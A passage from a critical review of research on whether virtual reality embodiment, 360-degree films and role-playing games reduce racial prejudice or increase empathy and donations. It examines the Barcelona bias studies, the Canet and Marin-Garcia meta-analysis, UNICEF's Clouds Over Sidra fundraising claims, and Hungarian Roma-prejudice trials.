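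The researchers did not test participants straight after the sessions, so it is unknown whether the effect was larger at first and had partly faded by the end of the week. It is also unknown how much longer the effect would have lasted.

### Hostile crowds and missing mirrors

In the group's next study, *Virtual race transformation reverses racial in-group bias* (Hasler, Spanlang and Slater, 2017), 32 White women described pictures with a virtual partner. Scores fell by nearly the same amount in both groups, 0.11 among women in the Black body and 0.09 among those in the White body. Among women in the Black body, scores fell more for those who liked their Black partner more, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards and treat it as an idea for another study.

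Banakou, Beacco and colleagues (2020), in *Virtual body ownership and its consequences for implicit racial bias*, then tested the setting directly. They gave each of 92 White women a Black or White virtual body and placed her on a virtual street corner for three minutes among about 80 White passers-by. In the friendly version, people smiled and nodded. In the hostile version, they stared angrily and often changed direction to avoid the participant. In the neutral version, they ignored her.

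With a neutral or friendly crowd, women in the Black body ended with less bias than women in the White body, after adjustment for their starting scores. With a hostile crowd, women in the Black body showed more bias than with the other two crowds, but about as much as women who had been in a White body. The hostile scene cancelled the benefit, and there is little evidence that it did further harm. This is a problem for using VR to show White people what racism is like, because the hostile scene was closest to that experience, yet the calm scenes without racism gave better scores.

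Two Italian teams ran the studies that come closest to independent replications. Marini and Casile tested 64 White women and analysed data from 58. Among the 24 who had a mirror, bias fell further with a Black body than with a White one, though the difference was barely significant. There was no significant difference among the 34 without a mirror. The mirror may be essential, since a seated person who looks down sees only part of her virtual body. However, each condition had so few people that chance could easily explain why only one result was significant.

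In *Behavioral and neurophysiological indices of the racial bias modulation after virtual embodiment* (Pyasik, Proverbio and Pia, 2023), the average bias score of the group with a Black body fell significantly, from 0.62 to 0.42. The score of the group with a White body fell from 0.45 to 0.38, which was not significant. The researchers concluded that the Black body reduced bias, but they tested each group only against its own starting point. A fair test compares the two changes, which differ by just 0.13 points. The group with the Black body also started higher, so it had more room to fall, and it still finished slightly above the other group. The researchers also recorded brain activity while participants read sentences that contradicted racial stereotypes. The unexpected word in such sentences produces a characteristic electrical response, which was similar in both groups.

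The table shows how much further bias fell with the Black body than with the White one in four of these experiments. The figures come from the averages and error margins in the papers, and the ranges are approximate.

| Experiment | People compared | Extra fall with the Black body | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banakou and colleagues, 2016 (a week later) | 59 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.40 |
| Hasler and colleagues | 32 | 0.02 | −0.37 to 0.41 |
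| Banakou and colleagues, 2020, neutral crowd | 32 | 0.20 | −0.04 to 0.44 |
| Banakou and colleagues, 2020, friendly crowd | 30 | 0.23 | −0.03 to 0.49 |
| Banakou and colleagues, 2020, hostile crowd | 30 | −0.07 | −0.33 to 0.19 |
| Pyasik and colleagues | 32 | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.36 |

Five of the six estimates favour the Black body, but only one range excludes zero. Hasler and colleagues' null result is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one from 2016. Excluding the hostile-crowd data, the results fit a common effect of about 0.2 points, or a third of the usual starting score. They also fit a much smaller effect if similar experiments with disappointing results went unpublished.

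### Larger studies

The larger studies are less encouraging, although neither repeats the Barcelona set-up. In *What my bias meant for my embodiment* (2024), 158 people toured a virtual university building on their own computers, without a headset. They had a White, Black or alien avatar, or none. Average IAT scores fell from 0.56 to 0.49 overall, with no sign that the avatar mattered. The paper attributes the fall to practice, since participants took the test twice in a short time. The study is weak evidence against the headset version, because participants felt little ownership of an avatar on a monitor and only 54% of them were White.

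The paper's review of earlier work makes the findings look more favourable than they were. It wrongly lists the Stanford job-interview experiment among those in which bias fell. It also says that changes have lasted up to several weeks, but the Barcelona experiment it cites tested people after one week.

In the other large study, Italians experienced an asylum interview in VR as either a Black applicant from Burkina Faso or a White applicant from Ukraine. The preprint, *Virtual Reality and Implicit Bias* (Kosic, Frisari and colleagues, 2025), reports 164 participants, and the published version (Frisari, Kosic and colleagues, 2026) reports 160. Bias did not change significantly among participants who played the Burkinabé applicant, but it rose among those who played the Ukrainian. The researchers suggest that the interview brought to mind a ranking of who deserves refuge.

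Neither group became less biased, so the exercise failed to reduce prejudice, and results like this are usually described as VR backfiring. Supporters of the illusion could still point out that bias seems to have been lower after the Black avatar than after the White one, as expected. In Barcelona, single sessions in a White body had also been followed by a rise in bias. Together with Groom and colleagues' result, the study at least suggests that official interviews are a bad setting for this sort of exercise.

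A few other experiments suggest that setting matters. In *Exploring the Effect of Cooperation in Reducing Implicit Racial Bias* (2020), participants' bias fell after they cooperated with a partner while in a Black body. Even the Tai Chi lesson backfired in an experiment on gender that the Barcelona group describes. Men who did it in a woman's body afterwards showed more implicit bias against women than those who did it in a man's body.

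### One week against a few hours

The 2016 result is surprising mainly because of two much larger projects led by the psychologist Calvin Lai. The first, published in 2014, compared 17 brief ways of reducing implicit racial bias. Examples of people who defied the stereotype worked best, while taking a Black person's perspective was among the least effective. *Reducing implicit racial preferences: II* (2016) tested whether the effects of nine interventions lasted, with more than 6,000 participants. All nine lowered bias scores immediately, but none still had an effect several hours to several days later.

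Banakou and colleagues think virtual embodiment succeeds because it is direct. Participants see their own arms and face as Black instead of having to imagine another person's perspective. That could be right, and Lai's projects don't rule it out because they did not include virtual bodies. But it would mean that one to three ten-minute Tai Chi lessons in a Black body achieved what a wide range of other methods failed to do.

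Chance is a simpler explanation. The 2013 experiment had 15 people in each group, so only an effect size (d) of about 0.75 or more would have been significant. If the true gap is 0.2 points and scores vary as much as they did in the 2020 experiment, a study needs about 60 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The one-week result comes from half that number. Its p-value of 0.004 would be unusual if the Black body had no effect, but researchers in a field make many comparisons, and the striking results get the attention.

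Practice on the IAT can't explain the difference between the groups, because both took the test twice at the same intervals and practice should have lowered both averages equally. Retest effects are a problem only for claims based on one group's change over time, such as the fall from 0.62 to 0.42 in Pyasik and colleagues' experiment.

The location of the final test may have mattered more. Participants returned to the Barcelona laboratory for it, which would have reminded each woman of the Black body she had worn there. Perhaps that memory lowered the score for a few minutes. Testing participants at home, or in a building they had never visited, would show whether the change persisted outside the laboratory.

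No team appears to have published a large, preregistered replication of the one-week experiment. In *Perspective matters*, Higgins, Alcock and colleagues (2024) found only 12 studies of racial attitudes that put people in virtual bodies, and called the findings contradictory. Their two meta-analyses pooled only four and five studies. The Barcelona experiments and Marini and Casile's used only White women, and most of those in Barcelona were students. These experiments therefore provide little information about men, older people or countries where White people have more daily contact with Black people.

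One longer study used questionnaires instead of the IAT. In *Exploring racism in immersive virtual reality*, 95 White, liberal students either experienced racism as a Black man in VR or did nothing. Those who used VR reported greater awareness and engagement at the second survey, two weeks after the first. All the students then took a 14-week course, after which the two groups no longer differed. The course may have brought the other students up to the same level, in which case VR only produced the change sooner.

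### Whether a lower score changes conduct

Even if the 0.2-point difference is real and lasts a week, it matters only if people with lower scores then treat Black people better. Banakou and colleagues note that the IAT has predicted eye contact, how far apart people stand and hiring decisions, sometimes better than questionnaires do, though they acknowledge that its use is controversial. But a score can predict behaviour without causing it. For example, a manager with a high score may interview fewer Black applicants because of the neighbourhood he grew up in and the people he knows, which also shaped his score. Lowering the score would not change his habits or his contacts.

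In a 2019 meta-analysis of 492 studies, Patrick Forscher, Lai and colleagues examined ways to change implicit measures, including the IAT. Many procedures shifted scores a little, mostly in single sessions, but the changes in scores did not explain changes in behaviour. There is therefore little reason to treat a lower IAT score as a proxy for better conduct, whatever produced it.

Unusually, Hasler and colleagues also recorded behaviour. People unconsciously copy the gestures of those they feel at ease with, and they usually copy members of their own group more. During the picture task, the virtual partner scratched an arm, touched her face or shifted her weight every five to ten seconds. Two coders watched recordings that hid the skin colour of both bodies and counted how often the participant made the same movement within ten seconds.

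Women in the Black body copied a Black partner about 40% more often than a White one. Women in the White body copied the White partner more, to roughly the same degree, though that difference fell just short of significance. Virtual skin colour therefore seems to have determined whom they treated as members of their own group. Their IAT scores, before or after, had no detectable relationship with how much they copied.

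This is a behavioural outcome, and the blind coding makes it more convincing than a questionnaire, but it is modest. The copying took place inside the headset, with an animated partner, while the participant still had the borrowed body. The favouritism changed direction, with the women warming to the Black partner and cooling towards the White one. Their old preferences may return when they take off the headset. Hasler and colleagues say that nobody has yet investigated whether the effect carries over to relations outside the simulation.

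One legal experiment measured something closer to a consequential decision. Salmanowitz (2017) presented its results in *Virtual Reality, Implicit Racial Biases, and the Unique Demands of the Courtroom* and published them the following year. Participants who had been in a Black virtual body judged a fictional crime. They had lower IAT scores, saw ambiguous evidence as less indicative of guilt and gave fewer guilty verdicts. Their ratings of the evidence best predicted their verdicts.

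Fewer guilty verdicts can come from jurors reading weak evidence more carefully, which would be a real gain, or from general leniency. Only verdicts on White defendants under the same conditions would separate the two explanations. The decision also had no consequences for the participants or for a real defendant. Salmanowitz listed replication, a larger pool of participants and better mock trials as the next steps.

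*The use of virtual reality in studying prejudice and its reduction*, a review of 64 studies, includes a better behavioural test. In an Italian experiment by Gamberini and colleagues, White participants met a virtual person who needed help. When time was short, they were less likely to help a Black person than a White one. Researchers could give this test to people a week after a session in either a Black or a White virtual body, to see whether being in the Black body had closed the gap in helping.

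## What the pooled virtual reality studies measure, and what happens with donations

Most of the experiments on homelessness and race were too small to support firm conclusions on their own. A meta-analysis combines many such studies into one estimate, so the chance errors of small samples tend to cancel out. Canet and Marin-Garcia (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Immersive Media on Prosociality*, combined 85 VR studies with 11,746 participants and found a small-to-moderate benefit. Most of the outcomes were based on what participants said in the minutes after they took off the headset.

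### How a meta-analysis combines studies

Analysts convert each study's result into an effect size, then average these, giving more weight to more precise studies. Canet and Marin-Garcia use Hedges' g as the effect size, which is Cohen's d with a slight correction for small samples.

Suppose one study with 30 people in each group finds an effect of 0.6, and another with 200 in each group finds 0.1. A plain average would be 0.35. If both studies measured the same true effect, the larger one should get about seven times the weight, which lowers the average to 0.16.

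VR studies don't all measure the same effect, because their films, audiences and comparison groups differ. Analysts therefore tend to use a random-effects model, in which the true effect varies from study to study. They estimate that variation and add it to each study's own uncertainty, which makes the studies' weights more equal. In the example, this raises the average to 0.29.

This is reasonable, but it gives small studies more influence, and small studies are often published only if their results are striking. Pooling can't remove this publication bias, because the bias pushes the average in one direction instead of cancelling out across studies.

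Heterogeneity is the variation between studies beyond what chance would produce. The usual measure is I², the share of the variation in results that sampling error can't explain, and in the example I² is 68%. When I² is very high, the average may not describe any particular VR experience well.

### Eighty-five studies and five kinds of outcome

Canet and Marin-Garcia took 66 of their studies from six earlier meta-analyses and added 19 that had appeared in 2023 and 2024. All used headsets, and all concerned people who face hardship or exclusion, such as refugees, disabled people and victims of bullying. The average effect was 0.44 in the older studies and 0.36 in the newer ones, with an I² above 80% in both sets. The researchers then ran 68 separate analyses, including one for each kind of outcome:

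| Outcome | Studies | Pooled effect (g) | Approximate 95% interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 57 | 0.48 | 0.25 to 0.71 | 94% |
| Intentions | 21 | 0.47 | 0.11 to 0.83 | 95% |
| Attitudes | 45 | 0.38 | 0.23 to 0.53 | 68% |
| Feeling close to the other person | 13 | 0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48 | 65% |
| Behaviour | 9 | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.26 | 22% |

The intervals are calculated from the p-values in the paper, and the actual interval for attitudes may be narrower. VR has the smallest effect on behaviour, at 0.14. If half of a comparison group gave money or signed a petition, about 56% of the VR group would do so. The ranking is tentative because Canet and Marin-Garcia found no significant difference between the five outcomes, but the intervals for empathy and behaviour barely overlap.

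Results for empathy differed enormously between studies (I² = 94%). If the true effects follow a bell curve, the figures imply that more than a quarter of the virtual reality experiences produced less empathy than their comparison conditions. In the most extreme case, a simulation of school bullying by Liu and colleagues, people who read a text version reported far more empathy than people who used the headset (g = −3.26). Headset users couldn't see the victim, who was shut inside a toilet cubicle, while readers could imagine the scene.

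The behaviour estimate is more consistent, but it also has problems. Canet and Marin-Garcia list 11 studies that recorded behaviour, of which six measured donations, three petition signatures and two helping. Their pooled estimate uses nine of them. They also report an I² of 96% for four first-person simulations with a behavioural outcome. That is mathematically impossible if those four are among the nine, whose results vary so little, so the two analyses must have used different data. The figure of 0.14 is therefore only a rough guide.

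The pool leaves out some null results, which makes its averages too high. Kandaurova and Lee gave no figures for donations of money in one experiment because the effect was not significant, and Steinfeld did the same for empathy, so Canet and Marin-Garcia could not include either result. They also restricted their review to journal articles, which excluded 27 dissertations, conference papers and other works that the earlier meta-analyses had covered. Null results are probably more common in such works than in journals.

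The pooled estimate for implicit racial bias also looks odd. It shows a large reduction (0.67) across five studies, but in one of them, the Stanford job-interview experiment, bias was higher after participants had a Black virtual body than after they had a White one.

### Compared with what, and about whom

The overall average also combines studies that made different comparisons. In 41 studies, researchers compared the headset with a less immersive version of the material, such as the same film on a screen. In eight, they compared it with ordinary perspective-taking, and in at least 13 they only measured people before and after the session.

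The headset had an average advantage of 0.53 over the same content on an ordinary screen. Its advantage over a screen on which viewers could turn the view themselves was 0.28 and not significant. Being able to look around may explain part of the benefit, though the difference between these two figures could be due to chance. The headset's advantage over ordinary perspective-taking was 0.31, also not significant. Cheap cardboard viewers that hold a phone had no significant advantage over screens.

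The subject of the film made a clearer difference. Studies about refugees, migrants and racism had an average effect of 0.53. The average was 0.09 in the nine studies about groups whom people often blame for their own difficulties, mainly homeless people and people who misuse drugs or alcohol. That is significantly lower than 0.53 and not significantly different from zero.

Canet and Marin-Garcia suggest that viewers respond less to people they hold responsible for their situation. If so, VR does least for the people others are most inclined to treat badly. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because some of the homelessness studies tested VR against another perspective-taking exercise, which is harder to outperform than an ordinary screen or no exercise.

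### The later measurements

All 68 analyses use only data collected immediately after the VR experience. Canet and Marin-Garcia required this so that the studies would be comparable. They used the same-day results from the Stanford homelessness research but not the eight-week follow-up. They also left out the later data from Phillips and colleagues, who followed Australian pupils aged 13 to 15 for three weeks, and from Branham's field experiment on prejudice in the Central African Republic, which included measurements five days after the film. They excluded Ingram and colleagues' trial of a bullying-prevention course altogether, because its only measurement after the VR experience came a week later.

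The largest pooled analysis of VR and prosocial responses contains no evidence on whether the change lasts, because all 68 results would be the same even if every effect had worn off by the next morning.

Canet and Marin-Garcia also excluded 21 studies in which VR was part of a longer course or training programme, because they could not separate the headset's effect from that of the other activities. This makes sense for a study of the medium, but the pooled figures may also miss the conditions in which VR is most useful, since a course with several sessions and discussion seems more likely to produce lasting change than one short film.

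### Which kind of empathy improves

The meta-analyses differ on which kind of empathy VR increases. *Virtual Reality Improves Emotional but Not Cognitive Empathy* (Martingano, Hererra and Konrath, 2021) pooled 43 studies with 5,644 participants and found that VR made people feel more compassionate but did not seem to make them imagine other people's perspectives, which is cognitive empathy. VR also increased empathy no more than cheaper methods, such as reading about people and imagining their experiences. Martingano and colleagues think that a moving scene arouses emotion automatically, while cognitive empathy takes effort, and a headset that supplies every detail leaves the user little to imagine.

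Canet and Marin-Garcia found the same pattern. The average effect on emotional empathy was 0.45 across 28 studies. For cognitive empathy it was 0.20 across 12 studies, with an interval from about −0.08 to 0.48. They say two other meta-analyses, by Ventura and colleagues in 2020 and Lee and colleagues in 2024, found the opposite.

The 2020 paper does not fit that description well. In *Virtual Reality as a Medium to Elicit Empathy*, Ventura, Badenes-Ribera and colleagues found a significant rise in both outcomes they pooled. The effect was 0.44 for empathy (95% interval 0.06 to 0.81) and 0.51 for perspective-taking (0.15 to 0.88). These figures are too close and too imprecise to show that VR improves one more than the other. The analysis included only seven articles and 335 people, and just one article had a control group.

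Because only one article had a control group, Ventura and colleagues measured how much each group changed from before the session to after it. Some of that change could come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find. The article with a control group was van Loon and colleagues' experiment, in which students spent a virtual day as "Steve" or "James" and some then met the other man. Ventura and colleagues list a highly significant rise in perspective-taking for those students, but van Loon and colleagues had found no detectable effect when they compared the same students with the control group.

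Lee and colleagues pooled more results, including 16 on cognitive empathy. According to Canet and Marin-Garcia, the questionnaire used most often for those 16 was the Jefferson Scale of Empathy, which was designed for health workers. Lee and colleagues classed it as a measure of cognitive empathy, but it also covers compassionate care. A nursing student who became more compassionate but no better at understanding patients could therefore score higher on cognitive empathy.

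Other researchers have suggested that Martingano and colleagues got a different answer because they defined VR broadly. The studies they pooled included rooms with images projected on the walls and simulations that used only sound. That can't be the whole explanation, since Canet and Marin-Garcia included only studies that used headsets and still found the same pattern.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. In Canet and Marin-Garcia's data, the effect on emotional empathy is statistically significant and the effect on cognitive empathy is not, but the two effects do not differ significantly from each other. There are fewer than half as many studies of cognitive empathy as of emotional empathy, so a real but modest improvement would be easy to miss.

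Only one of the 12 studies of cognitive empathy, a later experiment by Martingano and colleagues, tested how accurately participants could read other people's emotions. The others relied on questionnaires, many of which ask people how readily they see things from someone else's point of view. A person can try hard to do that and still misjudge what someone else feels.

### Behaviour change outside empathy research

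Researchers who use VR to change habits measure behaviour more often. In *Experiencing Change*, Hirzle, Jiang and Hornbæk (2026) reviewed 53 papers on VR and augmented reality, which adds digital objects to a view of the user's real surroundings. Most were about health or the environment, and only one was about empathy. The main outcome was real-world behaviour in 27 papers. Another 12 measured only intentions, five measured behaviour inside the simulation, and nine measured attitudes or something similar.

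Only nine of the 53 papers included a follow-up, between two weeks and three months later. Of the eight follow-ups that measured behaviour, five found a lasting benefit, two found none and one had mixed results. Fourteen papers compared behaviour after VR or augmented reality with behaviour after another method, and the results favoured the immersive technology in eight of them.

The most striking success was in treating fear of flying. Three months after treatment, 90% of the people who practised on virtual flights could fly, compared with 10% of those who only imagined flying. In another study, people with a fear of spiders improved further in the month after treatment with an augmented-reality spider. These results show that an immersive experience can change behaviour for months. But the patients wanted to change and could practise facing what they feared, while someone who watches a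 film about refugees may not want to change and usually doesn't practise anything.

The example closest to everyday relationships was a system by Yong and colleagues. People who were close to each other recorded a discussion about a conflict between them, then watched it from the other person's position. Hirzle and colleagues count the system as a short-term success.

The review's totals need some caution because it recorded whether each result was statistically significant but not how large it was, so a tiny benefit counts as much as the fear-of-flying result. Some of the behaviour was also self-reported. In one study, people said two weeks after a virtual accident that they were less distracted when crossing streets. In another, simulated driving under the influence of drugs made no difference to how often people said they drove in that state over the next three months. The search also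 required the phrase "behavior change", which empathy researchers seldom use, so the review can't show how often they do follow-ups.

### Where the Clouds Over Sidra figures come from

Donating is a good test of whether an empathy tool affects behaviour, because it costs the giver money, researchers can count it, and charities have used VR to encourage it. The best-known claims about VR and donations concern *Clouds Over Sidra*, the 360-degree film about a Syrian girl that Milk praised in his TED talk.

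Fortune (2017) combined two separate claims: that UNICEF had shown the film at its annual fundraising conference, where it helped to raise $3.8 billion, and that one in six people donated after watching it. The Borgen Project, an anti-poverty group, says the event was the Humanitarian Pledging Conference for Syria in March 2015, which raised $1.5 billion more than expected. Øverland and Seeberg (2019), in *Virtuell veldedighet*, trace the conference figures to the UN's own SDG Action Campaign and comment drily that either UNICEF's forecasts are poor or VR is an extremely effective way to raise money.

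The film's viewers at the conference were politicians and other decision-makers, and governments usually settle pledges of that size before their delegates arrive. An eight-minute film is unlikely to have added over a billion dollars. A forecast is also a poor substitute for a control group, because pledges can exceed it for many reasons.

The other claim is about street fundraising. Gabo Arora, who made the film with Milk, told Fortune (2016) that UNICEF had given cheap headsets to street fundraisers in 40 countries. The fundraisers had shown passers-by a two-minute version of the film. According to UNICEF's internal data, the share of people who donated rose from 1 in 12 to 1 in 6, and Arora added that the average gift grew by 10%.

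Several later reports repeat this result in other forms. Kariuki, writing for Hypergrid Business, quotes a UNICEF fundraiser's estimate that VR reduced the conversations needed to find a donor from between ten and thirteen to five or six, which is the same doubling expressed as conversations per donor. SOFII's *UNICEF Canada*, a fundraising case study, also gives one in six, along with a 73% increase in donations from face-to-face fundraising. These reports probably rely on the same internal records, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

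The doubling may well have happened, but it doesn't show that the film made anyone more generous. People who agree to watch a two-minute film on a headset in the street are already more interested than most people a fundraiser stops. The headset also attracts attention. Øverland and Seeberg report that, according to UNICEF, more people stop at its stands when it offers VR. Showing the same film on a tablet, or offering a free coffee, might also have raised the number of donors.

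The Stanford homelessness experiments avoided this problem by assigning participants to the headset at random, and donations hardly differed between the groups. Charities rarely use random assignment. In *How good is "VR for Good"?*, Nikolaou (2022) describes Amnesty International using VR to raise money on British streets and charity: water using it at a black-tie event in New York. Nikolaou found no available evidence on whether such uses work.

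### Experiments with donations

Controlled experiments on *Clouds Over Sidra* have mostly measured feelings and intentions. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how virtual reality can boost refugee crisis awareness and action* reports that people at Washington State University who saw the film in VR felt more sympathy than those who saw it on a computer screen. Øverland and Seeberg tested UNICEF's claim with 100 Norwegian students, only 21 of them men, and concluded that VR can make people more willing to donate. Canet and Marin-Garcia's review includes three experiments with the film. All three measured empathy and one also measured the intention to donate, but none recorded actual donations.

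To find experiments that did, one has to look at other films. Kristofferson, Li, Martingano, Dunivan and Pimentel, with their colleagues, ran the six experiments that Canet and Marin-Garcia list as measuring donation behaviour:

| Experiment | Subject of the VR experience | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Kristofferson, study 1 | A girl in India with a severe cleft lip | The same film on a screen with a movable view |
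| Kristofferson, study 2 | A shopping trip as an autistic child | The same film on a screen with a movable view |
| Li | An autistic child | The same film on an ordinary screen |
| Martingano | Refugee children | An audiobook or a waiting room |
| Dunivan | Refugee children | A film on a neutral subject |
| Pimentel | A community displaced by climate change | Other versions of the VR experience |

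Only the first three compare the headset with a screen. Kristofferson and Li present their results as evidence that VR can increase donations. Martingano and colleagues were less positive, and their paper's title refers to the "limited benefits" of such films for empathy and donations.

Canet and Marin-Garcia also pooled the results for 360-degree documentaries in which the viewer is a witness, such as *Clouds Over Sidra*. These films had a large average effect on intentions (0.72, from ten studies) and on empathy (0.67, from 23 studies). The effect on behaviour, from four studies, was 0.16, with an interval from about −0.02 to 0.34. According to their lists, every study of a 360-degree film that measured behaviour did so through donations. The films therefore made people much more likely to say they would help, but had at most a modest effect on how much they gave.

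An effect of 0.16 would add only about 50 cents to the average gift if each person could give up to $10 and gifts typically varied by about $3 around the average. UNICEF's street figures, a rise from 1 in 12 people donating to 1 in 6, correspond to an effect of about 0.4, which is above the top of the interval from the experiments. The two are not strictly comparable, since most of the experiments compared a headset with another way of presenting a story, and UNICEF compared it with a conversation in the street. Still, one would expect this gap if the headset attracted some of UNICEF's extra donors rather than persuading them to give.

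The true effect on donations may be smaller still, because some of the missing results are about donations. Kandaurova and Lee showed people a film about water scarcity in Africa, in a headset or on a screen, and found no significant effect on donations. Canet and Marin-Garcia could not use that result or the donation results from Walewijns and colleagues and from Gugenishvili and Nyström, who did not report how much answers varied within each group. Canet and Marin-Garcia classed all three results as intentions, along with the Stanford donations, although the Stanford participants had offered part of their own payment.

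In the laboratory experiment *When the "empathy machine" fails*, Nikolaou tested whether a VR film might lead to donations because the people in it seem to be physically there. Nikolaou used software to erase the people from a 360-degree scene and compared what viewers gave with and without them. The thesis that contains the study describes the overall effect of VR on social attitudes and behaviour as modest.

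UNICEF could test its own claim fairly cheaply by choosing at random, for each shift, whether a team of street fundraisers carries headsets or tablets with the same two-minute film. It would need to count the money from everyone the team approached, including those who refused to watch, and keep counting for a year, because people who sign up for monthly payments can cancel the following week.

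## Games and online role-taking exercises about minorities and the poor

Browser games need no headset and cost almost nothing per extra player, so researchers can recruit hundreds of people and survey them again by email. *Seeing the World Through the Other's Eye* (Simonovits, Kézdi and Kardos, 2017) describes a preregistered trial in Hungary of a browser game intended to reduce prejudice against the Roma, an ethnic minority who face widespread discrimination there. The paper reports that the effects lasted at least a month.

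### A Roma teenager looks for a flat

The game tells a story in about 25 screens of text, without pictures. The player plays an 18-year-old Roma who grew up in an orphanage and arrives in Budapest with 210,000 forints. Over three chapters, the player looks for a room to rent, shops for food and applies for jobs.

At the first flat the player visits, a woman says she has found another tenant, although she had agreed to the viewing an hour earlier. Another landlady doubles the advertised rent and shouts an ethnic insult down the stairs. A shopkeeper says a 24-hour shop is closed, then lets in a customer with lighter skin. The player eventually finds a run-down flat and a job packing boxes.

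Players make about six choices and toss a coin about five times. They read in the introduction that their destiny depends on their choices and some luck, but the landlords' rejections come in the same order whichever address players visit first.

The participants came from a long-running survey that began in 2006 with a representative sample of Hungarian eighth-graders. The team could reach about 2,600 of them by email, and 579, aged 25 on average, took part. Their attitudes to the Roma were close to the original sample's, though they were better readers. They had answered questions about the Roma in 2009, so the researchers could balance the two groups on earlier prejudice without raising the subject just before the game.

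The immediate result compares the Roma story with no activity at all, which is a weaker comparison than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, the control group played an unrelated online game. But the protocol in Simonovits and colleagues' appendix shows that the controls answered the prejudice questions before playing anything. Both groups played the unrelated game, in which they guessed emotions from photographs, after answering those questions.

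### What remained at the follow-up

The main outcome was a scale of agreement with statements such as "Criminality is in the blood of the Roma". Immediately after the game, players scored about 0.3 standard deviations lower than the controls (95% interval 0.14 to 0.46). The researchers equate this to half the difference between voters of Hungary's far-right and centre-right parties. The table shows whether this and the other outcomes measure feelings, conduct or something in between.

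| Outcome | When | Players compared with controls | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice against the Roma | Same session | About 0.3 standard deviations lower | Attitude |
| Prejudice against the Roma | Follow-up | About 0.15 lower, possibly zero | Attitude |
| Opinion of the Roma (0 to 100) | Follow-up | 3.9 points warmer | Attitude |
| Opinion of refugees (0 to 100) | Follow-up | 5.7 points warmer | Attitude |
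| Would vote for the far right | Follow-up | About 10 percentage points lower | Intention |
| Emotions guessed correctly | Same session | 66.9% against 64.7%, not significant | A test of skill |

The researchers did not record anything that participants did for or against a Roma person.

Dropout makes the results harder to trust. Of the 292 people assigned to the game, 34% did not complete the first survey, compared with 9% of the 287 controls. People irritated by the story may have quit, although earlier prejudice did not predict who left before the first survey. Simonovits and colleagues calculated that, allowing for the worst-case effects of dropout, the true reduction at follow-up could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.336. The lower figure is effectively zero, especially with a standard error of 0.089, although they count the range in favour of a lasting effect because it excludes zero.

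The researchers argue that the effect did not really fade between the two surveys. The figure from the first survey covers only people who finished the game, while the follow-up also included people who were assigned the game but never opened it. About 84% of the game group's follow-up respondents had started playing. Dividing the overall difference by 0.84 estimates the effect on those who played, which the researchers put at 0.25, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.46.

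The logic is sound, but the figure of 0.25 implies an overall difference of about 0.21. After adjusting for dropout, the team estimated a difference of between 0.14 and 0.16, which would give 0.17 to 0.19 instead of 0.25. The effect may have faded somewhat or hardly at all. A study needs about 700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.15, and this follow-up had 182 players and 203 controls.

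The voting result attracted attention because Jobbik was then a major party in Hungary. The 95% interval for the fall in its support runs from roughly 1 to 20 percentage points. The team added the question after writing its analysis plan, so this result was not preregistered. A gap of 10 points on a yes-or-no outcome equals an effect size of at least 0.2, which is larger than the adjusted follow-up difference in prejudice. It would be odd for the game to change votes more than it changed the prejudice behind them, so chance probably inflated the figure. The team also told people who would never vote to pick the party they liked most, and nobody checked how participants voted in a real election.

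The study also did not show that the game worked through empathy. The researchers had predicted that players would become better at guessing emotions, but found no significant difference. They suggest that players may have been tired after so much reading, or that the test may have been too crude.

On his blog, the statistician Gelman (2017) praised the trial's sample size and preregistration. One of his readers objected that participants can often guess what researchers want and answer accordingly, and another cited evidence that this happens less than critics assume. The purpose of this game was obvious, and some players complained in their comments that it gave a deliberately biased picture of race relations. Still, the wish to please a researcher probably weakens over a month, so this objection applies less to the follow-up than to the first survey.

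### Trying again in Hungary

Kardos had also co-written a printed role-playing book, *Gypsy Maze*, whose hero is a Roma adolescent. For *When the shoe does not fit*, Kende and colleagues (2024) adapted the book and tested it in a pilot study at high schools and two experiments with university students. In the first experiment, participants who usually take other people's perspectives readily expressed less prejudice than the controls, while those who rarely do so expressed more. In the second experiment, which was meant to confirm this pattern, the exercise did not reduce prejudice in either group.

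This was not an exact repeat of the online game, and students may have been less prejudiced to begin with. But it used a similar story about the same minority in the same country. Its failure makes it more likely that the original trial overstated the effect.

*Reducing housing discrimination in a challenging normative context* describes another Hungarian project, which came closer to measuring behaviour. Researchers working with a home rental website first ran an audit, comparing how landlords responded to applicants from different ethnic groups. They found pronounced discrimination against the Roma. They then showed people a short documentary that encouraged them to take a Roma person's perspective. Viewers became substantially more willing to rent to minority applicants in the short run, but this was self-reported. Repeating the audit with landlords who had and had not seen the film would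 show whether the film led landlords to invite more Roma applicants to view a home.

A trial in the Czech Republic may add some behavioural evidence. In *Overcoming negative ethnic sentiments*, Kartal (2025) registered a plan to show some participants a video about the life of a fictional Roma girl, then measure their support for the Roma through questionnaires and behaviour.

### Spent: does choice lead to blame?

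In the Hungarian game, players face discrimination whatever they decide. Players' decisions matter much more in *Spent*, an American game about poverty. An advertising agency made it in 2011 for Urban Ministries of Durham, a charity in North Carolina. The player is an unemployed single parent with $1,000 who must find work and housing and get through a month. A player whose car breaks down can pay for the repair and then be unable to afford the rent, or take the bus and lose their job for being late.

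Roussos and Dovidio (2016), in *Playing below the poverty line*, suspected this design could backfire. A player who controls everything that happens to the character may conclude that poor people control their own situation, and so blame them for it. The researchers randomly assigned 227 online workers to play *Spent*, watch a recording of someone else playing it, or play a game about preparing for natural disasters.

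| Group | Empathic concern (1 to 5) | Belief that poverty is controllable (1 to 6) | Warmth towards the poor (1 to 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played *Spent* | 2.98 | 3.03 | 34.2 |
| Watched *Spent* | 3.46 | 2.85 | 36.3 |
| Disaster game | 2.49 | 3.18 | 32.5 |

Watching improved all three measures significantly compared with the disaster game. Playing increased empathic concern but did not significantly change the other two, though it may still have had some effect. After adjustment for age, politics and other differences, the 95% interval for warmth ran from 1 point colder to almost 5 points warmer, an effect size of about 0.5 at the top of the range. Players also believed slightly less strongly than controls that poverty is controllable, which is the opposite of what the blame theory predicts.

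The advantage of watching over playing is also uncertain. Roussos and Dovidio compared each group's attitudes with those of the controls, but did not report comparing players with watchers directly. They also excluded everyone who had seen one of the four recordings, partly because it was shorter than the others and partly because its viewers had shown less empathy and liking. Excluding people for the second reason makes watching look more effective than it was.

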